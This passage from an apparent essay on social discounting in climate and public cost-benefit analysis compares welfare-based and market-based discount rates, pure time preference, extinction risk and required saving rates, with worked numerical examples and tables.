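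They then give every good a "shadow price", the amount by which social welfare rises when the public sector supplies one more unit of it. A small project that makes a profit at shadow prices raises welfare. Drèze and Stern (1990) observe in *Policy Reform, Shadow Prices, and Market Prices* that no other set of relative prices can identify every such project.

A dollar next year is a different good from a dollar this year, so it has its own shadow price. Drèze and Stern define the discount rate as the yearly rate at which the social value of the unit of account falls. If an extra dollar of public money adds 100 units to welfare this year and 97 next year, the discount rate is 3.1 percent. The definition does not require the rate to stay constant over time or to equal the return on private investment. Drèze and Stern find that the discount rate equals the social return on private investment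 only under conditions that are "neither straightforward nor general". Their formulas include, as a special case, the average of savers' and firms' rates that some supporters of the market-rate approach recommend.

Their planner can be a government that runs everything or a single official who has to take taxes and other departments' decisions as given. An official appraising a flood barrier cannot choose how much the country saves, so has to ask whether the barrier raises welfare at the present level of saving. The official's model has to include where the money comes from, because displacing investment harms future people more than displacing consumption does. In this theory, opportunity cost is part of predicting a project's consequences.

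Drèze and Stern examine economists' attempts to do without welfare functions. Very few projects would pass if a government approved only those that make nobody worse off. They see no merit in judging projects by whether the winners could compensate the losers when no compensation will be paid. Adding up everyone's gains and losses in dollars still involves a value judgement, that an extra dollar matters equally whoever gets it, which they do not find attractive.

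They also reject the idea that project appraisers can ignore inequality because the tax system deals with it. Taxing the rich to help the poor has drawbacks, such as weakening incentives to work. Even a government with the best possible income tax would therefore stop redistributing before an extra dollar was worth the same to everyone, so it would still matter who gains from a new road. Lord Roskill, the lawyer who chaired an inquiry into a third London airport, refused to accept weighting gains by who receives them, but Drèze and Stern report that some of the economists most strongly opposed to such weighting later accepted it.

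### What a government has to specify

A government that wants to use the method must first decide whose well-being counts. Fleurbaey and Zuber's framework covers everyone now alive and everyone who might live later. A government may prefer to give its own citizens more weight than foreigners or the unborn, but the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* (2017) that this would justify at most a flat reduction for outsiders, whenever they live, and not a discount rate. If unborn people count for half, their weight should be the same in 2126 and 2226, but a yearly rate of 0.7 percent would reduce it from about half in 2126 to a quarter by 2226.

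The next choice is the measure of well-being. Well-being might depend on consumption alone or also on health and length of life, in which case health will generally need a different discount rate from money. The government can assess each year separately or look at whole lives, and people's own discount rates play the role described above only if it looks at whole lives.

A government must also distinguish between how much a person gains from an extra dollar and how much weight it gives to that person's gains. *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?* (2026) shows that the social discount rate alone does not reveal this weight, because the rate compares money for old people today with money that today's young people will receive when they are old. A government could settle that comparison and still not know whether a dollar available now should go to a pensioner or a student.

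Finally, the discount rate depends on how the government combines people's well-being, even after it has fixed δ and η. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider a case where humanity faces the same small chance of extinction every year and the population grows steadily. If the government maximizes total well-being, population growth doesn't affect the discount rate. If it maximizes the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, the rate rises by roughly the growth rate of the population. People in the distant future will exist only if humanity has survived for a long time, and by then so many people will have lived that a gain to one of them hardly raises the average. With population growth of 1 percent a year, a rate of 3 percent would become about 4 percent, and the present value of a benefit a century away would fall by more than 60 percent.

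Both ways of adding up welfare have problems. Maximizing total welfare implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximizing average welfare implies that adding a miserable life can be an improvement if everyone else is even more miserable.

For the numbers, Drèze and Stern suggest starting with simple questions, such as how much a government would take from one person to give a dollar to another. They also show how to work backwards from a judgement about saving. In an economy where capital always earns the same return, the best share of output to save is

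(1/η) × (1 − δ / return on capital)

Suppose capital returns 5 percent and δ is 1 percent. A government that thinks the country should save 40 percent of its output is committed to an η of 2, and one that thinks 25 percent is enough is committed to an η of 3.2. Drèze and Stern warn that the result depends on the model. When economists infer η from a government's actual policies, they also have to assume that those policies were the best available by the government's own standards. Drèze and Stern would rather use such calculations to start a discussion with the government about its values.

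They advise analysts to present results for several welfare functions, because people disagree about values and the disagreement may not affect the decision. In the fifty-year example, ministers who disagree about whether η is 1 or 2 will disagree about a project that returns 2 percent, but they can all approve one that returns 3 percent.

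## Whether opportunity cost and democratic choice require the market rate

Fleurbaey and Zuber defend the welfare approach against two objections. The first is that a government that discounts at less than the market rate will pass over better investments. The second is that it will overrule its citizens, whose saving and borrowing show how they weigh the present against the future.

The objection about investments looks strongest over a century. A dollar in a fund that earns 5 percent a year grows to $131.50 in a hundred years, while a dollar in a climate project that returns 2 percent a year grows to $7.24. A government that discounts at 1 percent values the project's benefit at $2.68 today, more than its $1 cost, and may approve it even though the fund would have given the people of 2126 about eighteen times as much.

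The officials in the example went wrong by leaving the fund off their list of options. Officials who use the welfare approach avoid this mistake if they discount both options, since at 1 percent the fund is worth $48.62 today. No discount rate can reverse the order of two payments that reach the same people in the same year.

### Who consumes the fund

The fund grows to $131.50 only if no one spends it for a hundred years. If its owners spend it after twenty years, the choice is between the $2.65 it has grown to for people in 2046 and $7.24 for people in 2126, and which is better depends on the discount rate.

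| Discount rate | Fund, spent after 20 years | Climate project, after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $2.17 | $2.68 |
| 1.5 percent | $1.97 | $1.63 |
| 5 percent | $1.00 | $0.06 |

The project wins at 1 percent and the fund wins at 1.5 percent. The two are equal at about 1.26 percent.

At 5 percent the fund is worth $1 today whether its owners spend it in 2046 or in 2126, because it grows at the same rate at which the official discounts it. The market rate is convenient because the official doesn't have to ask who will consume the money or when. But $2.65 for one generation and $131.50 for a much later one are very different outcomes, and a government that cares about the difference has to work out who would eventually consume the money in its alternative use.

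Supporters of the market rate can reasonably reply that the owners need not leave the whole fund untouched. Even at a 1 percent discount rate, the fund beats the project if a little over 1 percent of it stays invested for the century, compounding at 5 percent.

The reply assumes that the money will stay invested, but nobody alive today can stop a government in 2060 from spending it. That government would find it harder to use up the benefits of a cooler climate, although it could still do so by emitting more. The choice between leaving people in 2126 the fund or the project therefore depends partly on how much the present generation trusts the generations in between.

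### What the project displaces

Kelleher recommends a method that some economists call the consumption-equivalent approach. The analyst works out what people would have consumed each year if the project had not taken the money, and counts that lost consumption as a cost of the project. The analyst then discounts all consumption, lost or gained, at a single rate derived separately, for example from a welfare function.

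In one example, a $100 project delivers a single benefit in a hundred years, the welfare rate is 2 percent, and the market return is 5 percent. If taxpayers would otherwise have invested the $100 and spent the earnings, they lose $5 a year forever. At 2 percent, that stream is worth $250 today, so the project's opportunity cost is $250. The table compares this case with two others.

| What would have happened to the $100 | Benefit needed in 100 years | Yearly return this requires |
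|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers would have spent it at once | $724 | 2.0% |
| They would have invested it and spent the earnings each year | $1,811 | 2.9% |
| They would have invested it and left it alone for the century | $13,150 | 5.0% |

A government that discounts at 5 percent requires $13,150 in all three cases, but this is right only in the last, where the displaced investment would have compounded without interruption.

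In the middle case, the market rate would still be right for a project that paid the same sum every year forever, because it would have to pay $5 a year, a 5 percent return, to replace what taxpayers lost. The standard American practice is to treat the return on capital and the rate that consumers receive as the upper and lower bounds for the discount rate. Li and Pizer (2018), in *Discounting for Public Cost-Benefit Analysis*, show that these bounds arise when benefits reach consumers in a two-period model or as an endless stream of equal payments. A single benefit a century from now fits neither description, and the longer the wait for such a benefit, the closer the required return comes to the consumers' rate.

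Gollier also distinguishes projects that displace productive capital from projects that displace consumption, but his ethical rate of about 3.5 percent is higher than the safe market return. He would accept a safe project that returns 3 percent if the money came from a sector that earns 2 percent, but he would "strongly reject" it if the money came out of the present generation's consumption. Considering where the money comes from can therefore make a government stricter with public projects as well as more lenient.

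The method takes more judgement than looking up a yield. Governments pay for most projects out of one pool of taxes and borrowing, and officials can only estimate how much of a given tax people pay by saving less. An error in that estimate can matter a great deal, since the figures in the table range from $724 to $13,150 depending on it. Officials who use a single market rate avoid making the estimate by assuming the most demanding case, in which people pay the whole tax by saving less.

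### Costs that private returns leave out

A fund's return also overstates the benefit to society if the fund's investments do damage that their owners don't pay for. Kelleher takes this point from the philosopher John Broome (1992). Most private investment adds to greenhouse gas emissions, so a 5 percent private return is worth less than 5 percent to society. Climate economists have particular reason to take this into account, because they study such damage.

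Subtracting the damage from the return requires choosing a discount rate first, because the damage lies decades ahead. In the table of funds and projects above, the fund that its owners spent after twenty years beat the climate project by 34 cents at a 1.5 percent discount rate. If the fund's investments also cause $1.49 of damage in 2126, the lead disappears at that rate. But an official who discounts the damage at the 5 percent market rate values it at about one cent and still recommends the fund, so the market rate determines the choice that the correction was supposed to settle.

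Millner and Heal reach a similar conclusion with a formal model in which production warms the climate. The best policy in the model is a tax on producers equal to the harm they cause. If the tax took a fifth of what capital earns, a private return of 5 percent would fall to 4 percent. To set the tax, a government must know how people value future damage, which it can't learn from the prices it observes before it acts. But if the government has no way to correct the harm, the existing market return still measures how consumers trade the present for the future, and in the model it remains the right rate for small projects.

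Kelleher calls Broome's argument "decisive" against using private returns to measure opportunity cost, and for climate policy that seems right. The argument has less force against a market-rate approach that compares a project with government bonds, and analysts still have to ask what else the money could do.

### Testing for welfare and testing for compensation

Goulder and Williams (2012) argue in *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation* that part of the dispute comes from using one rate to answer two questions. They separate a "social-welfare-equivalent" rate from a "finance-equivalent" rate. The Ramsey formula gives the first, which a government can use to assess whether a policy raises social welfare. The second is the pre-tax return on an extra unit of capital, which a government can use to assess whether a policy's winners could compensate its losers.

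Suppose a climate policy costs $100 now and brings $1,000 of benefits in a century, and that the welfare rate is 2 percent and the finance rate is 5 percent. The benefits are worth $138 today at the welfare rate, so the policy raises welfare, but they are worth $7.60 at the finance rate.

The lower figure is the most that future people could pay the present generation, and they would pay it through public debt. The government would borrow now, give the money to the people who bear the policy's cost, and leave the debt to the people who benefit. If it borrowed the full $100, the debt would grow to $13,150, while the policy would produce only $1,000 to repay it. The winners therefore cannot fully compensate the losers, but the policy still raises welfare if no compensation is paid.

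Goulder and Williams think that each test can support a recommendation, so neither rate is purely descriptive. They consider the welfare test broader because the compensation test ignores who gains and who loses. On their account, Stern and Nordhaus could both be right. To show how much the choice of rate matters, they report two runs of Nordhaus's model. The first uses 4.3 percent, a rate for Nordhaus based on different parameters from his 5.5 percent. The best policy in that run cuts carbon dioxide emissions by 14 percent in 2015, with a carbon price of $35 a ton. With Stern's 1.4 percent, the cut is 53 percent and the price is $360.

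If a policy raises welfare but fails the compensation test, Goulder and Williams say the right choice depends on the alternatives. If the government can only accept or reject the policy, it should accept it. If it could instead make the same sacrifice to increase the country's capital, for example by reducing its budget deficit, it should do that. The objection about better investments therefore still matters when choosing between policies, and it applies more strongly to a finance minister, who can change the deficit, than to an official who can only approve or reject a sea wall.

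Millner and Heal give another reason to use market prices, one that doesn't depend on accepting the market rate as the right way to value the future. Suppose a government cares mostly about people in 2126 and is considering a project that costs $100 and pays $120 next year. At a market rate of 5 percent, it can sell the claim to that $120 today for $114.29, recover its cost and invest the remaining $14.29, which would be worth about $1,880 after a century. Almost any government would want the project, because it could use the gain for whatever it values. Millner and Heal prove that if markets are perfect and the project is small, a positive present value at market prices is enough to justify it, whatever the government's welfare function. They also prove that a positive present value is not necessary, so a project that fails the market test may still be worth doing.

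### Kelleher's five approaches

Kelleher accepts that different questions call for different rates and takes the idea further than Goulder and Williams do. He sorts the positions in the climate debate into five approaches according to what an analyst is trying to find out.

| The analyst's question | Source of the discount rate | Kelleher's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Would the money earn more in the market? | Market returns | Rejected |
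| Could the winners compensate the losers? | Market returns | Rejected |
| Which future do people alive today prefer? | Market rates, as evidence of their patience | Compatible with the two below |
| Which future contains the most value? | Ethical argument about what is good | Compatible |
| Which future is best once justice and rights count too? | Ethical argument about everything that matters | Compatible |

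Economists seldom mention how the last two questions differ. A rich country might pay a poor one because it owes compensation for harm its emissions caused, or simply because the money will do a lot of good there. The United Nations climate panel treats the first reason as a matter of justice and the second as a matter of value, and it uses welfare functions to measure only value. Kelleher thinks that Stern's rate is an answer to the question about value, while the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, who has criticized Stern's parameters, is asking about everything that matters. If so, their numbers don't conflict.

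Kelleher rejects the market return as a measure of opportunity cost for the same reason as Broome. Like Drèze and Stern, he objects to the compensation test because the losers may never receive any compensation, and he adds two technical faults. Economists usually apply the test by adding up what people would pay for a change or accept to put up with it, but this sum doesn't reliably show that compensation is possible. The more awkward fault is that a change and its reversal sometimes both pass the test.

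These technical faults matter most for large policies. Millner and Heal note that when a project is too small to alter prices, a positive sum does show that the winners could compensate the losers. So the faults are a strong reason to distrust the test for global climate policy, but only a weak reason to stop using it for a bypass.

A government could also meet the complaint about unpaid losers by paying them. Kelleher describes such a proposal in Nordhaus's review of Stern. Under it, the present generation cuts emissions by the amount that Nordhaus's model recommends and borrows just enough to keep its own consumption unchanged. Later generations inherit the debt and the better climate. Nordhaus concluded that everyone living more than fifty years from now would still gain, and that Stern's deeper cuts would fail the same test. Kelleher takes this as a sign that Nordhaus wants market rates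 because he is applying a compensation test. The American government working group that estimated the cost of carbon emissions in 2010 openly gave that test as one reason for relying mainly on market rates.

Researchers can use the three approaches that Kelleher accepts without contradicting one another, because each answers a different question. But a treasury has to either build the barrier or not build it, and Freeman and Groom advise the British Treasury to publish only one discount rate for any given benefit. If the present generation's preferences favour rejecting a policy and the ethical ranking favours approving it, a minister still has to decide which question the government is asking.

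### Buying back the debt

The bond example in the British review shows that the opportunity cost objection does not depend on a fund or a century-long horizon. The bond that Freeman and Groom describe costs £92.21 but is worth £104.45 when discounted at the official 3.5 percent, so by its own method the government should buy back its debt.

Supporters of the welfare approach can agree. The purchase takes money from taxpayers today and spares later taxpayers the payments on the bond. A government that discounts the future at 3.5 percent should favour that exchange, which matches Goulder and Williams's advice to cut the deficit. But the country saves more only if taxpayers cut their spending to pay for the purchase. If they draw on their savings instead, the former bondholders have more to invest and the taxpayers have the same amount less, so total investment does not change. The £12.24 gain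 then appears only because the calculation leaves out what the taxpayers would have earned on those savings.

By the same reasoning, a government should borrow when the official rate is higher than the yield on its bonds, because each new bond raises more money than the present value of its repayments at that rate. The 5 percent in the example is an illustration. In March 2026 medium-term British bonds yielded about 2 percent after inflation, by the Treasury's measure, so at a rate of 3.5 percent the method would have implied that the Treasury should issue more debt. Freeman and Groom don't recommend either course, since the Treasury's manual doesn't set the overall level of spending.

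Barrage (2018), in *Be careful what you calibrate for*, finds that a government whose discount rate is below the market's would need the capital subsidy mentioned earlier, as well as a high carbon price, to close the gap.

The Ramsey formula gives a rough size for the subsidy. With η at 2 and growth of 2 percent, households with a δ of 1.5 percent want a return of 5.5 percent before they will save more. A government with a δ of 0.1 percent wants them to keep saving until the return has fallen to 4.1 percent. To persuade them, it would have to add 1.4 percentage points to their return, a subsidy of about a third, whereas most governments tax capital income.

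Barrage finds that without the subsidy, the government's best carbon tax may be as much as 50 percent below the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from an extra ton of emissions. If the government put that damage at $200 a ton, its best tax might be $100. The tax is lower because climate policy affects how much households save. People who expect a safer and richer future may save less for it, so that part of what the carbon tax adds to the future comes out of other investment.

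Barrage's result shows that adopting a low rate for the climate alone has a cost, but not that the government's low rate was wrong.

Freeman and Groom respond to the gap by treating market returns as evidence. They tell the Treasury that the discount rate is by definition a welfare rate, and then ask how best to estimate it. If the errors in the two sources are unrelated, their formula for combining them is

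rate = w × welfare estimate + (1 − w) × market estimate

w = (M + B) / (S + M + B)

where the market estimate has already had its average bias removed. S is the variance of the error in the welfare estimate, M the variance of the error in the market estimate, and B the uncertainty about how far market rates differ from welfare rates. If S, M and B are equal, w is two-thirds. A welfare estimate of 3 percent and a market estimate of 2 percent would then give 2.67 percent.

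Market evidence drops out of the formula only if the welfare estimate is perfect or the market return carries no information, and Freeman and Groom think neither is true. They admit that nobody can measure w and that choosing it is a matter of professional judgement. A reader who thinks market returns are weak evidence of what we owe people in 2126 can make B very large and end up close to the Ramsey formula, so the old disagreement remains as a disagreement about which values to use in the formula.

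### Whether market rates are democratic

The other objection is about who should choose the discount rate. The economist Martin Weitzman complained, in a passage that Kelleher quotes, that economists should know the difference between their own preferences for apples over oranges and those of other people. On this view, Stern had not tried to infer how society trades the present for the future, so the public had no reason to think his conclusions rested on anything but his own values. Millions of people reveal in markets what return they require to postpone spending. A government that discounts at 1.4 percent when its citizens want 5 seems to replace their judgment with that of a few advisers.

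However, a market gives people unequal influence, unlike an election. A person who invests $1 million moves interest rates a thousand times as much as a person who invests $1,000, and a person with no savings and no access to credit hardly moves them. When people think as citizens, they may also want their country to leave more to future generations than their own saving suggests.

In the 1960s the economists Amartya Sen and Stephen Marglin argued, in what became known as the isolation argument, that this difference need not involve any inconsistency. Suppose a country has a thousand citizens with the same preferences. Each can invest $1 and leave $1.50 to her own heirs. She values a dollar for her heirs as much as 50 cents for herself, and a dollar for a stranger, whether alive now or in the future, as much as ten cents for herself.

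If a citizen invests $1 on her own, she gets a return she values at 75 cents, so she keeps the dollar. Under a proposed law, everyone would have to invest $1. She would still lose 25 cents on her own family's investment, but each of the other 999 families would give up $1 and gain $1.50. She values each family's net gain of 50 cents at 5 cents, for a total of almost $50. She votes for the law, and so does everyone else, although none of them would have invested alone.

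An economist would infer from this country's savings market that its people require a return of more than 50 percent to wait, but would infer a lower figure from their votes, even though the people and their values are the same. The results differ because voting lets each person secure everyone else's contribution in exchange for her own.

The result depends on how people feel about strangers' descendants. Suppose each citizen values a dollar for a stranger's heir at only 5 cents, half as much as a dollar for a stranger alive today. She then discounts other families' futures as steeply as her own. Each of the other families now gives up something she values at 10 cents and gains something she values at 7.5 cents, so she votes against the law, and the vote gives the same result as the market. The argument therefore works only if people are more impatient for themselves than they are on behalf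 of society. That is a plausible claim about attitudes, but we can't confirm it from interest rates.

The argument supports a law that makes everyone save more. It justifies a lower discount rate for public projects, and so accepting projects with low returns, only if the government has no better way of carrying out what the voters want.

### People who cannot trade yet

The people with the most at stake in long-term policy take no part in markets or elections because they don't exist yet. Parents care about their children, and this might bring the children's interests into market prices. Millner and Heal examine this possibility in a model as favourable to it as possible. In the model, each generation cares about its own consumption and about everything its children care about, so its concern extends to all later generations, and no generation wants to undo its parents' plan.

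Even then, market prices reflect only how much the living care. Suppose a generation lasts thirty years and parents give their children's well-being half the weight of their own. This amounts to a discount of about 2.3 percent a year. A government that considers only the parents will use the same figure. If it also gives the children a direct weight of, say, a quarter, their well-being counts for three-quarters as much as their parents', and the yearly discount over that generation falls to about 1 percent. Any direct weight makes the government discount future well-being less than market prices imply. Millner and Heal describe giving direct weight only to people now alive as "a kind of 'tyranny of the present'".

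Someone might object that this counts the children twice, once through their parents' love and once on their own account. But the same is true of anyone whose friends care about him, and few people would deny him a vote for that reason. The model gives no reason to choose a weight of a quarter rather than a tenth or one, so the argument shows which way a government should depart from the market but not how far.

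A similar problem arises within a single life, a point Millner and Heal credit to the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy. Suppose a woman at thirty gives her well-being at seventy half the weight of her current well-being, and at seventy gives her well-being at thirty half the weight of her current well-being. Only the thirty-year-old can act on her view, because the seventy-year-old can't go back and save more. If a government gives both views equal weight, well-being at the two ages counts the same and the discount disappears. Caplin and Leahy find plausible conditions under which the market outcome is the most impatient of the outcomes that respect people's preferences over their lives. A government that chose a more patient outcome would still be following its citizens' preferences, although it would favor those of their older selves.

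### Paternalism

Critics of the welfare approach call it paternalistic because a planner imposes an ethical view on a society that has not asked for it. Millner and Heal concede that this description is accurate, though it lacks some nuance. They reply that nobody can avoid ethical judgements. Even an economist who tries to measure each person's well-being directly must decide how to combine the results. Facts about how people live can also help a planner choose δ and η.

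One defence of departing from market rates distinguishes imposing tastes on people from correcting their mistakes. Market prices reflect beliefs as well as preferences, and some beliefs are false. Researchers cited by Millner and Heal found that American farmland prices respond to forecasts of climate change, and more strongly in counties where more people believe that the world is warming. Where few people believe it, land prices probably understate the coming damage. A government can use the best available forecast in those counties without overriding its citizens' tastes. This defence applies to estimates of the growth rate and the damage from warming, but not to a low rate of pure time preference (δ), because a person who cares little about the twenty-third century has made no factual error.

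For that reason, the better answer to Lucas's complaint about unaccountable analysts is for ministers to choose and publish δ and η themselves, so that voters can punish them for the choice. Kelleher thinks economists on the other side, who derive the rate from the present generation's behaviour, shouldn't claim to have found out what is right, but should say that they are reporting what people now alive prefer and deliberately leaving out other things that matter morally.

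Voters may still choose a high rate. If they did so knowingly, a government that followed them would be acting democratically but could still be treating people in 2126 unfairly. Citizens in a democracy have the right to decide how much the future counts, but they don't have to decide as savers, and their vote doesn't show what people who couldn't take part would have chosen.

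## Whether later well-being should count for less

The choice of δ is a value judgement, so both a zero and a positive value need an ethical argument. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, describes δ as a hurdle rate on well-being. If δ is 1.5 percent, a policy that takes one unit of well-being from someone this year must give about 4.4 units to somebody a hundred years from now to break even. If the gain also comes this year, one unit is enough. The hurdle is the same even if people in 2126 are poorer than we are.

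### The case for zero

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that, from an impartial point of view, the date of a person's happiness makes no difference to its value. The economist Arthur Pigou thought impatience showed that "our telescopic faculty is defective". Frank Ramsey, after whom the formula is named, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of the imagination. The economist Roy Harrod, in a passage that Freeman and Groom quote, described pure time preference as "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion".

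Greaves asks how the value of curing someone's headache could depend on the year if her circumstances, her psychology and what she deserves all stay the same. Derek Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. Nobody thinks an arrow that wounds a stranger does less harm the farther it flies, and he saw no better reason to discount harm because it happens later.

Someone who doesn't share this intuition still has to deal with two awkward results. The first, pointed out by the economist Tyler Cowen, is that a positive δ conflicts with the principle that a change is an improvement if it helps one person and hurts nobody. Suppose a frozen embryo will become a woman called Sarah, whose lifetime well-being will be 80 if she is born this year and 90 if she is born a century from now. Nobody else's life will be affected. With δ at 0.5 percent, the later life counts for only about 55,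 so the welfare function ranks the earlier birth higher, although it is worse for Sarah and no better for anyone else. Governments don't face choices like this, but the example shows that a positive δ can count against an outcome that nobody has reason to regret.

If δ, the discount rate on well-being, also applies to the past, then at 1.5 percent a death in 1926 was more than four times as bad as a death today, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, governments will regret their own choices. Suppose officials in 2026 can provide 100 units of well-being in 2050 or 120 units in 2070. At 1.5 percent, the 120 units are worth only 89 units in 2050, so they choose the 100. In 2070 their successors, who count past and present well-being equally, will wish the officials had chosen the 120, and the officials can foresee this. John Broome has pressed this objection. Greaves considers the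 inconsistency fairly mild, because nobody will want to reverse the decision while that is still possible.

The case for a zero rate of pure time preference does not require people to be patient in their own lives. The American economist Robert Solow thought a society should act as if the rate were zero when it deliberates "in solemn conclave assembled". A man can therefore spend his bonus on a holiday and still want his government to treat his great-grandchildren's well-being as equal to his own.

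### The chance that nobody will be there

Most defenders of a zero δ accept Stern's reason for setting it at 0.1 percent: the people who would enjoy later well-being may never exist. If humanity faces the same chance h of extinction every year, its chance of surviving for t years is e^(−ht). Multiplying future well-being by this probability has the same effect as adding h to δ, but it reflects only the chance that people will exist, not how much their well-being matters if they do.

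| Yearly chance of extinction | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 90% | 61% |
| 0.7 percent | 50% | 3% |
| 1 percent | 37% | 0.7% |

The top row is Stern's figure, which one respondent to Freeman and Groom's survey thought looked "sort of pulled out of thin air". The middle row corresponds to the astronomer Martin Rees's 2003 suggestion that humanity had about an even chance of surviving the next century. The bottom row is a 1992 estimate by the economist David Newbery, which the British Treasury cited to support including a separate 1 percent for catastrophe in its 3.5 percent rate. If the risk were as high as Newbery's estimate, reducing it would be more urgent than appraising roads.

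The Treasury's 1 percent seemed plausible partly because about 1 percent of the British population dies each year. Freeman and Groom reject this as evidence because the people who die are replaced. They imagine two societies with constant populations and the same well-being every year. In one, each person dies at 65 and is replaced by a newborn, and in the other this happens at 70. A discount rate based on the chance of death would give the future less weight in the first society, although the only difference is how soon new people replace the old ones.

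Including extinction risk in the discount rate also assumes that no policy can change the risk. Suppose a programme to deflect asteroids cut the yearly risk from 0.1 to 0.09 percent. Humanity's chance of surviving the century would rise from 90.5 to 91.4 percent, but an analyst who discounted at a fixed 0.1 percent would not count this benefit. Most catastrophes would leave survivors, and poorer survivors would need help more, which is a reason to lower the discount rate. Freeman and Groom therefore recommend keeping extinction out of δ and modelling disasters separately.

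### Special duties to those close to us

Kenneth Arrow took the argument for impartiality seriously but doubted that morality requires it. He quoted Rabbi Hillel's question, "If I am not for myself, then who is for me?", and the one that follows it, about what a person is if he lives only for himself. Parents may put their own children ahead of strangers' children, and Arrow thought that a generation may likewise give itself some priority, as long as it recognises duties to later people.

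Several philosophers, including Parfit, have replied that Arrow's point concerns what people are obliged to do rather than what is valuable. A mother can believe that another child's happiness matters as much as her own child's and still buy a birthday present only for her own. On this view, the welfare function should weigh all generations equally, and a separate principle should determine how far the present generation may favour itself.

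The reply works only if the welfare function measures how good an outcome is. Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, objects that the usual philosophical criticism attributes to economists a method they need not accept. An economist could use a welfare function to rank outcomes by everything that bears on a decision, including special duties, as in the last of Kelleher's five approaches. A positive δ would then mean that the present generation may put itself first, without implying that a headache in 2126 hurts less than one today. Kelleher considers three further objections and concludes that pure time preference might still be defensible in some circumstances. But he ends with an argument that, if sound, would be decisive against the form of it used in much of welfare economics.

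A constant rate δ fits special duties poorly in any case. Economists apply the same δ to all later well-being, whoever receives it and whatever the policy does to them, but ordinary partiality has limits. Parfit noted that it doesn't extend to inflicting serious harm. A government may spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, but it may not move atmospheric nuclear tests to another ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead. The weight we give outsiders also stops falling at some point, which is why Tarsney allows at most a flat reduction for them. With δ at 1.5 percent, the well-being of someone in 2526 counts for about one part in 1,700 of ours, and hardly anyone gives a stranger alive today so little weight.

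In *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) defends a version of Arrow's view that he calls "discounting for kinship" and responds to Parfit's objections. He acknowledges several apparent limitations but argues that they largely disappear when a decision concerns the whole global community, as climate policy does. A family's partiality covers only its own descendants, but when everyone now alive decides together, all later people are descendants of those deciding.

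Even if Mogensen is right, partiality permits a generation to favour itself but does not require it to. A government that relied on this argument would have to say how much priority it was claiming, and the argument gives no reason to choose 0.5 percent over other rates. The point about harm also seems hard to set aside for climate policy, because emissions damage later people's lives, which is worse than failing to benefit them.

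### Endless futures

A different argument for a positive δ comes from infinite sums. Suppose a policy lowers well-being by 1,000 units now and raises it by a thousandth of a unit every year forever. If δ is zero and human history never ends, the total gain is infinite, so the policy counts as worthwhile, although the gains take a million years to make up for the loss. If δ is 0.1 percent, all the gains together are worth one unit, so the policy does not count as worthwhile. With δ at zero, a history in which everybody flourishes forever also has the same infinite total as one in which everybody just gets by, so adding up well-being cannot show that the first is better.

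One might hope for a cleverer rule than adding up. Koopmans's 1960 derivation of the discounted welfare function began with conditions that a ranking of endless streams might reasonably meet. Three of them are the most important:

- Continuity means that a tiny change in well-being never makes the ranking jump.
- Separability means that trade-offs between some periods do not depend on what happens in others.
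- Stationarity means that if two futures begin with an identical year, removing that year and moving everything else forward leaves their order unchanged.

Koopmans proved that a ranking that meets these conditions, along with some technical ones, has to discount later well-being.

The economist Peter Diamond found a related conflict in 1965. Suppose odd-numbered generations all have a well-being of 1 and even-numbered generations all have 0. Raising one generation from 0 to 1 is surely an improvement. But the histories before and after the change both contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so rearranging who gets what can turn one into the other. A rule that ignores every such rearrangement would have to call the two histories equally good. Diamond showed that a conflict remains even if the rule ignores only rearrangements of finitely many generations. Such a rule cannot meet all three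 of these conditions: comparing all infinite streams of well-being, responding continuously to small changes and counting every gain as an improvement.

Greaves reports several replies. Gollier points out that a government needs to know only whether a policy improves on the status quo, which it can often tell without identifying the best possible future. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed that equal treatment is compatible with a complete ranking if one relaxes the continuity condition. Others observe that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. If one accepts Stern's constant 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, expected well-being adds up to a finite number.

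Partha Dasgupta's reply matters most for policy. Even if these theorems require δ to be positive, any positive number will do, including one far too small to affect a decision, so they don't support 1.5 percent, or even 0.5. Freeman and Groom conclude only that choosing zero "is not costless" for anyone who wants a coherent ranking over an infinite future.

### How much the present would have to save

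The most practical objection to a zero δ is that it would ask the present generation to give up too much. In the simplest case, an economy lives entirely off its capital, which always earns the return r. The Ramsey formula says that consumption should grow at the rate

g = (r − δ) / η

Capital has to grow at the same rate to support this consumption. Income is r times the stock of capital, and growth requires saving g times the stock, so the share of income to save is g / r:

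saving rate = (r − δ) / (ηr)

Drèze and Stern use the same formula to infer η from a judgement about saving. With r at 4 percent, δ at 0.1 percent and η at 1, the formula gives a saving rate of 97.5 percent. A family with $1 million of capital and an income of $40,000 would save $39,000 and live on $1,000. The family's consumption would not reach $40,000 a year for almost a century, but its descendants two hundred years from now would spend more than $2 million a year.

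Arrow calculated that under plausible-looking assumptions, a δ of zero would require people to save over two-thirds of their income. The requirement arises because invested money grows, so later people gain far more goods than present people give up. Greaves compares the complaint that this is too demanding with the familiar complaint that utilitarianism requires the rich to give most of their money to the poor. She finds the complaint about saving more compelling, because the people who sacrifice are poorer than those who benefit.

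| δ | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 97.5% | 49% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 percent | 87.5% | 44% | 29% |
| 1.5 percent | 62.5% | 31% | 21% |

The table gives the saving rate at a 4 percent return. A positive δ does little to solve the problem. With η at 1, raising δ from Stern's value to Nordhaus's still leaves people saving 62.5 percent of their income, and lowering that to 25 percent would take a δ of 3 percent. Doubling η halves the required saving at any δ. Dasgupta and others therefore conclude that Arrow's result is a reason to choose a higher η, which measures aversion to inequality, rather than a positive δ.

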